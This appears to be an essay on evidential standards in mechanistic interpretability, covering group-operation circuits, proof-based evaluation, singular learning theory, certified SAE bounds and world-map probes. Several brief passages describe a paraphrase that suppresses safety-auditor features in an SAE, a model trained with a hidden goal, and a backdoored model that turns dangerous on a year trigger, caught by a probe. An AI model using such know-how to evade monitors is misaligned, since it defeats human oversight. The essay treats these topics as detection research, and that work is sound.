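Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a well-behaved rule for combining any two. A harder example is the group S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Multiplying two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends the idea of rotation to such groups. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the elements. The rotations in modular addition are one example. On this account, a small network trained on S₅ looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and compares the result with each possible answer c. It does this using the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), which is highest when c = ab.

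Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, except in a simple case where the matrices are single numbers. They argue that its neurons instead test for membership in sets called cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move object 1 to position 5.

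The product of two rearrangements moves object 1 to position 5 if the first moves object 1 to some position j and the second moves whatever is in position j to position 5. A neuron can check whether these positions match by adding two numbers. The first rearrangement contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it sends object 1. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which position it sends to position 5. The sum is 0 exactly when the positions match. The rearrangements that move object 1 to position 5 are one of 25 such sets, one for each object and position, and knowing which sets the product belongs to is enough to identify it.

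The neuron's ReLU turns a sum of −4 into 0, which looks like a match, so the network needs other neurons with different signs to catch these cases. Stander and colleagues therefore replaced every ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −4 into 4. Accuracy averaged 100% across 128 networks and the loss fell, although changing a trained network's nonlinearity would normally be expected to ruin it. They also predicted that reversing the signs of both inputs' contributions would do no harm, while reversing only one would destroy the cancellation. Accuracy was 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

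Stander and colleagues say that the matrix account doesn't predict the improvement from the absolute value. They also argue that most of the evidence for that account fits theirs equally well. For example, the network's scores correlate with the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), but the number of cosets that ab and c share also correlates with that trace.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes using proofs to judge explanations. We can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input. If we understand how the network works, we should be able to prove nearly the same thing with much less computation, because we know which cases behave alike and which parts hardly matter. We can then judge the explanation by the length of the proof and by how close the proven accuracy is to the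 true accuracy.

The main task was to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs, each trained from a different random seed, averaged 99.92% accuracy. These networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 60 gets roughly 40 times as much attention as 57.

There are almost 17 million possible lists. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on certain simplified lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original list. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. In total, they wrote 102 proof strategies, including these:

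| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Simplified lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof, with a better way to bound sums | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Shorter proof, without it | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

With the simplified lists, the proof takes about four million times less computation and loses less than 5 percentage points. The last two rows show how much the result depends on how the proof handles what it leaves out. Suppose one part of the network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10, so the total is always 0. The worst cases for the two parts taken separately are 0 and −10, which only guarantees a total of at least −10. Combining the parts' dependence on y into one term before finding the worst case avoids this loss.

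Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a worst-case ablation. A proof has to allow for whatever values of the unexplained parts of a network would do the most damage, rather than choosing one replacement for them. Success is therefore much stronger evidence, since it can't depend on a lucky choice of replacement, but failure is hard to interpret.

The main obstacle is noise that has no known structure. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small terms, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If their signs are random, they typically add up to around 1 or less. Without an argument that they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues had a similar problem when they simplified each of the matrices that determine attention. The simplified product was close to the real one, but the error bound they could prove was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established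 nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for heuristic guarantees about typical cases.

The experiments support the link between understanding and proof. Among proofs of the same length, the proven accuracy tended to be higher for networks that fitted the simplified description of attention more closely. But the proofs produced no qualitatively new insights, and the networks were tiny. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it grades any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity, regardless of how it was found. This is an advantage over IIA and circuit faithfulness, which have no built-in reward for simplicity.

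An accuracy bound still describes only how often a network's outputs are right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network and one that matches its internal steps. A short proof makes a match with the internal steps more plausible, because it would be hard to find without using some real structure in the weights, but it doesn't prove that match.

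### Which account of groups can prove more?

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied this method to the dispute over S₅ and also found structure that both sides had missed. The matrices of a representation can permute a small set of vectors, as the rotations of a square permute its corners. For the most common representation in these networks, the set contains five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron's weights come from projecting such vectors onto a line.

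This accounts for both sets of observations. The neurons are built from representations, as Chughtai and colleagues said, and they are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues said, because several rearrangements move a given vector to the same place. It also explains why, in the earlier results, networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the first and 10 for the second, and a circuit needs a neuron for every pair, so the first takes 25 neurons and the second 100.

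To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network's weights and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, the program calculates the margin by which the ideal network prefers the right answer, and a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is 5 and the limit is 3, the real network must be right. If the limit is 7, the program has proved nothing about that pair, though the network may still be right. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program calculates the limit using the real weights.

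They ran it on 100 networks. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, and it took a third as long as trying every input. A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. They reported no separate figure for the matrix account, which does not explain how the ReLUs would carry out the multiplication.

The new explanation also gave no guarantee for roughly half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these failures and found that many of the networks departed from the explanation, for instance by lacking neurons for some of the pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The proofs therefore exposed a gap that the earlier observations had not, since all 100 networks used representations and cosets as the two earlier papers described.

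The 0% score for cosets is weaker evidence against that explanation than it seems. Wu and colleagues wrote the program for this rival explanation themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when turning an informal account into a proof. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless bound as only weak evidence against it.

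In their most telling experiment, they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset explanation could not be right, and the results went in the same direction. The predictions about signs and absolute values were numerical and surprising, but a rival explanation that nobody had formulated at the time would evidently have passed the same tests.

### Singular learning theory and the stages of training

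A more ambitious use of mathematics is to predict how networks change during training without first working out their algorithms. The statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. Its central quantity for a trained network is the local learning coefficient, λ. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Ignoring logarithmic factors, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero.

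If a network has one weight w and its loss is w², the loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. The volume of that range is 2ε^½, and λ is the exponent, ½. If the loss is w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ = ¼. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ = d/2. A network with many redundant weights has a λ much lower than d/2, so λ works as a measure of complexity that counts only the weights that make a difference.

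The theory says that with n training examples, a Bayesian learner (one that weighs all settings by how well they explain the data) prefers the region of weights with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the loss. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ that is 10 higher. The learner should switch to the complex solution when 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 examples. This is a numerical prediction that could fail. However, real networks learn by gradient descent, so applying the theory to the course of training requires a further assumption that gradient descent behaves similarly.

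*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) supports this assumption in a very small network. The paper shows mathematically that regular polygons are special arrangements of the network's feature vectors. Networks trained by gradient descent moved between such arrangements, and the loss fell as λ rose.

A larger test gave a mixed result. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model and used the curve to divide training into five stages. The stages matched changes in what the model had learned, which included common pairs of words, then longer phrases, and then the circuit for continuing repeated sequences. The match was not guaranteed, because calculating λ uses no information about words or circuits. But in one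 stage λ fell along with the loss, so lower loss does not always come with higher complexity. The theory also didn't predict when the stages would occur or what the model would learn in them.

Joar Skalse argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. The theory's main results describe the limit of infinite data, where more traditional theory already implies that learning succeeds, but the puzzle is why networks do well with limited data. A preference for functions with low λ helps only if those are the functions that occur in the real world, which the theory doesn't show.

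A change of variables illustrates the second point. Suppose the loss is w² and we write w as u³, then train u instead. The network can compute the same functions, but the loss is now u⁶ and λ drops from ½ to ⅙. A designer could use this trick to give almost any function, however complicated, a low λ. Low λ therefore doesn't mean "simple" in the everyday sense unless something about the network's architecture makes it so.

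Defenders have largely accepted that the theory alone can't explain why neural networks' preferences suit real data. They reply that formulas for infinite data often work well at realistic sizes, that the link between λ and other kinds of simplicity is an open research question, and that λ is still useful for detecting changes inside a network. The last reply seems the strongest, but it changes what the theorems contribute. If λ is valuable because its curve lines up with stages of learning, the evidence for its value is experimental. λ should then have to outperform simpler measures of the same stages, such as the sum of squared weights, which also changed at different rates in different phases of grokking.

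### Certified bounds for sparse autoencoders

Proofs about whole language models are not yet feasible, but Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove bounds for SAEs attached to real models. They bound how far an SAE's reconstruction can be from the activation it is supposed to reproduce when someone rephrases the text. Reconstruction error is usually averaged over ordinary text, so it doesn't measure the worst case.

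They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a word in each and replaced earlier words with synonyms. For every variant, they recorded the activation at the chosen word. They then took the lowest and highest value of each entry across these activations, which gave the smallest box containing all of them. They wanted to find a number δ such that no entry of the SAE's reconstruction is off by more than δ for any point in the box.

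A box contains infinitely many points, so the proof tracks ranges through the SAE instead of single values. If a neuron's input lies between −1 and 2, its output after a ReLU lies between 0 and 2. These ranges always contain every possible output, but they can be much too wide. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two terms as independent gives a range from −1 to 1. Ladner and Althoff use a method that keeps track of many such connections, and they checked the steps they added to it in Lean. They also search the box for bad points, which gives a lower bound on δ.

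In GPT-2, the certified δ was below 1 for the SAE at layer 1, but it grew in later layers. The largest error found by searching also grew, so the increase isn't only due to conservative proofs. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer 6 SAE with a loss that penalises large error ranges. This cut the certified bound by about 90%, to a median of roughly 50. The retrained SAE also used about 14 features per input instead of 74, though it reconstructed the original sentences slightly less well.

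The same method can guarantee that a feature stays among the 20 most active if fewer than 20 other features could reach that feature's lowest possible value within the box. Only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features passed this test. The others may still stay in the top 20 in practice, since a failed proof doesn't show that they drop out.

Ladner and Althoff report that a trivial synonym change in the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online" removes the biological features that a safety auditor would rely on. They found this by searching the box around the activations for the point that best suppressed those features, but that point need not correspond to any sentence. A box built from a few paraphrases contains many combinations of values that no text produces. The guarantees are sound for every point in the box, but the failures may exaggerate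 how easily real rewording can mislead an auditor.

Some changes in the features are also correct. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases, so the features of an SAE that accurately reflected GPT-2's state should sometimes change too.

Each proof covers one layer and takes the box at that layer as given. To verify a whole model, Ladner and Althoff would have to show that every activation leaving one layer's box lands inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are still about five times too small for this. A proof for the whole model would still be about reconstruction, and an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the true features.

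## A checklist for formal claims, applied to one published result

Few claims in interpretability come with a proof, so readers usually weigh several weaker kinds of evidence, and the six criteria from the start can serve as a procedure for doing so. The first step is to write the claim as one sentence and look at its verb, because the evidence needed depends on it. "We can read a place's location from the activations" needs a sound measurement. "The model learned to represent location" also needs a comparison with a network that has not learned it. "The model uses location" needs an intervention, and "the model stores location as two coordinates" needs evidence against other ways of storing it.

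| Criterion | Question | Evidence to ask for | Example of a pass | Example of a fail | Claim left after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Do the symbols measure what the words say they measure? | The unit, the estimator, and the result in a case where the word doesn't apply | The reading on a sentiment direction flips when the context negates a word | Binned "information" falls in a network that loses none | The same number under a more accurate name |
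| Derivation | Do the assumptions hold, and does the theorem support the conclusion? | A measurement of each assumption in the network itself | An accuracy bound calculated from the real weights | An SAE recovery theorem cited for a chatbot whose activations nobody has checked | "If the assumptions hold, then …" |
| Comparison | Does the result beat a null model? | The same method's score where the mechanism is absent | Part-of-speech probes on BERT's middle layers | Sentiment probes on BERT | "The activations contain this information" |
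| Intervention | Does changing the component change the behaviour as the claim implies? | An ablation with a stated replacement, next to ablations of random components | Removing any of five key frequencies harms modular addition, and removing any other doesn't | Removing the supposed carry directions from Llama hardly affects its sums | "This component correlates with the behaviour" |
| Uniqueness | Does the evidence exclude rival explanations? | A named rival, and an input on which it predicts something different | The Pizza formula fits one network far better than the Clock formula | A neuron that could detect either doctors or men | "The evidence fits both accounts" |
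| Prediction | Could the claim have failed? | A number stated in advance, and how likely it is under a rival | Repeating both names makes GPT-2 choose the wrong one far more often | Word vectors for any category form a simplex | "This describes the data so far" |

A fail is usually a reason to reword a claim rather than to discard it, which is why the last column matters most.

### Reading a map from activations

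Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether language models contain a literal map of the world. They collected almost 40,000 place names from around the world, with separate sets for the United States and New York City. Three other sets had dates for the deaths of historical figures, the releases of songs, films and books, and the publication of news headlines. They ran each name or headline through models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families and recorded the residual stream at its last token (a word or piece of a word).

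Let A be a matrix with one row of activations per name, and let Y hold the true coordinates or dates. The probe is the matrix W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term discourages large weights. Multiplying a new activation by W then gives a predicted latitude and longitude, each a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The claim has no other formal content, and there is no theorem to check. None of the mathematics is decorative, because the scores can't be computed without W.

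These are the results for the largest model, Llama-2-70b. R² is the share of variance that a probe explains on names it was not trained on. The proximity error for a place is the fraction of all places whose predicted locations are closer to its true location than its own predicted location is, so guessing gets 0.5. For the last column, the probe's training data omitted every name from the country, state, borough, century, decade or year being tested.

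| Dataset | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Proximity error | Proximity error, group omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

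The nonlinear probe, a small network with 256 neurons, barely improves on the linear one and is slightly worse on three of the six datasets. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, "or at the very least" that a linear map can decode them. The weaker wording is safer because a linear probe shows that some direction predicts longitude, but doesn't establish that moving a place 10° east always shifts the activation by the same vector.

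Whether a representation is "linear" also depends on the coordinates. The probe's scores are for a flat map with an edge in the Pacific. Fiji, at about 178° east, and Samoa, at about 172° west, are neighbours, but their longitudes as numbers (178 and −172) are 350 apart. A model that represented places as points on a globe would have an accurate map that is not linear in longitude. Few places in the data are near the 180° meridian, so the jump there probably lowers the probe's scores only a little.

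### A map or a list of countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves describe the most serious rival explanation, which is that the model has no map, only a separate feature for each country. A probe could assign each country's feature the latitude and longitude of that country's center, then add up the results. The map would then be in the probe, which learned it from the coordinates in its training data.

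A probe that used only the country could score very well. If longitudes have a standard deviation of 70° worldwide and 15° within a typical country (invented but plausible figures), its R² would be 1 − 15²/70², or 0.95. That is higher than the 0.911 in the table, so we can't tell from the headline score whether the probe found a map or a list of countries.

The score for US places is more informative because they are all in the same country, but a list of states could still produce it. Testing at each smaller scale rules out a list at the scale above. At the smallest scale tested, New York City, the linear probe explains only about a third of the variance.

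The tests with omitted groups address this directly. A probe that has never seen a French place can't have learned where to put the feature for France. When Gurnee and Tegmark omitted a country, the error more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5, and the probe tended to put the country in roughly the right direction but not in the right position. They call this weak evidence for a map, since a hierarchy of features could produce it too. For example, a feature for Europe could put French towns somewhere in Europe. In New York City, omitting a borough raised the error close to what guessing would give.

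The results on this test are much better for time. Omitting a century of historical figures raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119, which would be surprising if the model had an unrelated feature for each century. The evidence for an ordered scale is considerably stronger for time than for space, although the paper's title treats the two alike.

### The comparison with random networks

Gurnee and Tegmark did not run their probes on networks with random weights. They found that scores rose through the first half of the layers, that larger models scored higher, and that Llama-2 models did much better than Pythia models. They suspect Llama-2 did better because it was trained on about seven times as much text. These results suggest that training matters, but they don't show how much of the 0.911 score the model would get from the words in the names.

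About a quarter of the world places were listed with a state or province, which reveals roughly where they are. Gurnee and Tegmark moved it to the front, so that "Dallas County, Iowa" became "Iowa's Dallas County". This kept the state's name out of the last token, but later layers can still copy it there. A model that represents Iowa's location can then place Dallas County fairly well without any information about the county itself.

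*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the missing comparison for one small model, Pythia-160m, using the same world places. The null models were 100 copies of the network that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights in every later layer.

The embeddings alone, before any layer had processed the name, gave an R² of about 0.45, which was about 100 standard deviations above guessing. After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations.

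A gap of 25 standard deviations can still be small, because the standard deviation is measured across the random copies, and copies that share the same embeddings may all score nearly the same. If their standard deviation were 0.004, a Z of 25 would be a difference of 0.1 in R², and if it were 0.001, the difference would be only 0.025. A paper should report this difference along with Z, because Z shows that the gap is not an accident of one random draw but doesn't show whether it is large enough to matter.

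The result is also less damaging to the original claim than it may look. The model learned its word embeddings from text, so the 0.45 may itself include learned geography. Testing whether training added anything at all would require randomising the embeddings too.

The replication also averaged the activations over all the tokens in a name, while Gurnee and Tegmark used only the last one. Averaging gives the probe "Iowa" directly, even at the first layer, so the embeddings would probably have scored lower under the original procedure. Llama-2-70b is also more than 400 times the size of Pythia-160m. Because of these differences, subtracting 0.45 from 0.911 would not show how much Llama learned. A probe on Llama's own embeddings would be a better start, and only the probe would need training.

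### What the neurons do

None of this shows that the model uses the probe's directions. To test whether it does, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights resemble those directions and intervened on a few of them in Llama-2-7b.

Their best experiment tested a neuron in layer 19 whose activation had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts stating that a famous work by a named creator "was written in 19", so that the next token had to supply the decade, and fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values. This changed the model's top prediction for all three works they tried. They compared the neuron with nine others from the same layer. The result could easily have been negative, because a neuron can track dates without affecting what the model writes. Three works and one neuron are a small sample, though,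 and a reader should also ask whether the neuron's activation reaches those values on real inputs.

For space, they only ablated neurons. They set one neuron at a time to zero, ran the model on Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten contexts where its predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten were about climate, and in seven the model had to complete a Köppen climate classification code. For the other, all ten were about Europe or European places, and in five the missing word was "Europe".

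These lists fit the rival explanation at least as well as they fit a map. The first neuron may respond to tropical climates, which would correlate with latitude, and the second may simply detect Europe. The lists are also hard to judge because any neuron has ten worst contexts, and Gurnee and Tegmark give no lists for random neurons to compare them with.

A more direct test would be to move a city's activation along the probe's longitude direction and ask the model about time zones or neighbouring cities. If the answers moved east by the right amount, the result would be hard to explain with a list of countries.

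### The strongest wording the evidence supports

Gurnee and Tegmark conclude in their abstract that language models learn linear representations of space and time and "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They are careful elsewhere, and describe the idea that these representations underlie a fuller world model as a conjecture. After the audit, the claim would read roughly as follows:

*In Llama-2 models, a linear map recovers the approximate locations and dates of well-known places, people and works from the activations, and it does so better in the middle layers than in the first ones. For dates, the map extends to periods missing from its training data. In a small Pythia model, the trained layers add a little to the geography already present in the word embeddings. At least one neuron in Llama-2-7b that tracks release dates influences the decade that the model writes.*

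This is still an interesting result. It does not include the claim that the models use a map of the world, which may be true but which these experiments did not test.

### Standards proposed in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have proposed reporting standards, and they would have caught different problems in this case.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks authors to declare the questions, allowed explanations and error measure behind a result. An explanation's loss is its average error over the questions. For the world map, the questions are the coordinates of the test places, the allowed explanations are linear maps, and the error is squared distance. Dividing this loss by the variance gives 1 − R², which is 0.089 for Llama-2-70b. Authors should report the size and uncertainty of this remaining error, compare it with null models, and list any other explanations that fit equally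 well.

The workflow separates faults that people often lump together. A result may be noisy, no allowed explanation may fit it well, several incompatible explanations may fit it, or the measured quantity may not be what the claim is about. The world map result uses almost 40,000 places, so noise is not its main problem. The list of countries is an example of several explanations fitting, and moving from "a probe can read it" to "the model uses it" changes what the claim is about. More data of the same kind would not fix either problem.

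Lee and colleagues require claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and rate four families of methods. Concept bottleneck models, one of the four, first predict concepts chosen by experts (such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray) and then base their output on those concepts.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
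| Attention maps | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The ratings have some support. For SAEs, Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing harmful requests, found using chat data, that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Experts have improved a bottleneck model's predictions about knee X-rays by correcting its concepts, but such concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks. Still, a rating for a whole family is little help in judging a particular claim. The space probe deserves its "yes" for reproducibility, since a second group probed Pythia-160m, one of the models in the original study, and also found location there. But reproducing the result doesn't rule out the list-of-countries reading. Lee and colleagues make the same point about their neuron that could detect either doctors or men, since both readings are reproducible.

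A third proposal comes from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that explainability research has produced methods faster than it has defined what they are for. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while 11% gave any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. About 20% emphasised theory, but on closer inspection the theory typically addressed side issues. The percentages are rough, because the model's answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of only 25.

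Their checklist requires a precise definition, falsifiable claims, a test of faithfulness that matches the stated aim, a concrete application, and an evaluation with the intended users. Applying the last two to Gurnee and Tegmark would be unfair, since they didn't promise a tool. Moshkovitz and colleagues mostly agree, because they criticize methods presented as useful to somebody, not research meant to advance the science of networks.

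Barez and colleagues would have caught the most problems here because they have rules specifically for probes. They ask for control tasks, the simplest adequate probe, results for every layer, checks across random seeds and data splits, and an intervention before any claim that the model uses the information. A probe's success can show that information is present, but its failure can't show that the information is absent, and neither result can show what the model does with it.

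These standards all give more guidance on testing one explanation than on choosing between two that pass. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed using what philosophers call explanatory virtues, such as simplicity. Simplicity would favour two coordinates over some 200 country features. But a network need not be simple in a way that people recognise, and the neuron that seems to detect Europe suggests that this one may not be. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that if a network contains two identical pathways, we cannot use simplicity to choose between them. Explanatory virtues seem most useful for deciding which explanation to test first.

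### How strict should the field be?

Most researchers would accept these questions in principle but disagree about when a paper has to answer them. Requiring every answer before publication would delay or prevent work that turns out to be valuable. Gurnee and Tegmark's maps, for example, gave other researchers something definite to check, and someone did. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a broader version of this objection, that deep learning advanced through methods that worked before anyone understood them. They reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, rising accuracy on new data, and that explanations have none.

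Pragmatists think they can supply one. Barez and colleagues describe a programme in which Neel Nanda and several co-authors judge research by its effect on concrete tasks that stand in for future safety problems, without insisting on methods that look inside the model. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and teams who did not know the goal competed to find it. A team's success is easy to recognise, whatever one thinks about the true structure of the network.

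Realists want more than that. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and that a good account has to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Leo Gao, whose position Barez and colleagues also summarise, argues that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures, so the field should aim for complete explanations. Gao proposes working towards them gradually, with researchers starting with loose measures, improving their methods until they do well on those, and then adopting stricter ones.

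*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds to both realists and pragmatists. Identifiability matters even more to realists, because they want the one true mechanism and so need evidence that singles it out. A pragmatist's task, like any other test, can produce false positives (the "dead salmons" of the title) if it has no null model.

A safety probe described by Barez and colleagues shows why claims of usefulness need a baseline. The model behaved normally when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gave 2024. Researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, subtracted its average activation with the answer "no" from its average with "yes", and used the resulting direction to detect dangerous behavior. The probe ranked a dangerous case above a normal one more than 99% of the time, although the question had nothing to do with years.

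That is enough to catch this model, and demanding a full mechanism would be pointless. But the researchers attribute the success to the two kinds of activation being so far apart that many directions separate them. If a random direction did nearly as well, the question about danger would have contributed little, and there would be less reason to expect the detector to work on a model whose bad behaviour is less cleanly separated. People who deploy the detector therefore need to know how well a random direction does as much as theorists do.

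How strict to be therefore depends on the claim and on how people will use it. An exploratory paper can skip most of the table if it keeps to the wording in the last column, but it should still run the easy tests, such as shuffling labels or rotating activations. These require no retraining, and spending an afternoon on them seems unlikely to limit a researcher's freedom.

### Can a checklist become decoration?

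A checklist, like a theorem, can fail the removal test. If deleting the completed checklist from a paper would leave every claim unchanged, and no result from it could have changed them, it was there to impress reviewers.

Authors can easily fill in a checklist without being rigorous. For example, they can satisfy the row on comparison by choosing a null model that anything would beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its workflow doesn't stop people from choosing a task on which their favourite explanation wins, and only requires them to disclose the choice. Barez and colleagues admit that the thresholds in their framework may be arbitrary.

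Even an exact formula can give a result that depends on the author's choices. Barez and colleagues define the specificity of a component as its effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If ablation changes the target by 0.6 and two related behaviours by 0.2 each, specificity is 0.6. If the author replaces the controls with two unrelated behaviours that change by 0.02 each, specificity rises to 0.94, though the component is the same. Barez and colleagues ask for relevant controls, but the formula doesn't measure relevance. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn of measures that are "mathematically precise but practically meaningless", and a checklist full of numbers could easily produce more of them.

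The notation in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is itself open to criticism, since much of it renames measures that researchers already use. For example, interchange-intervention accuracy becomes 1 minus the loss. One useful consequence is that removing questions from a task can never reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, so narrowing the task can't make an explanation unique.

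The best protection is probably for authors to fill in the last column first, writing down before each test the weaker sentence they will publish if the claim fails. Reviewers could then compare the verb in the abstract with the results, which takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on a threshold. For the world map, the entry in the comparison row would have been that "learn" becomes "contain" if random layers do as well as trained ones. Running the random networks would also have been decorative if no score could have changed the word "learn" in the abstract.
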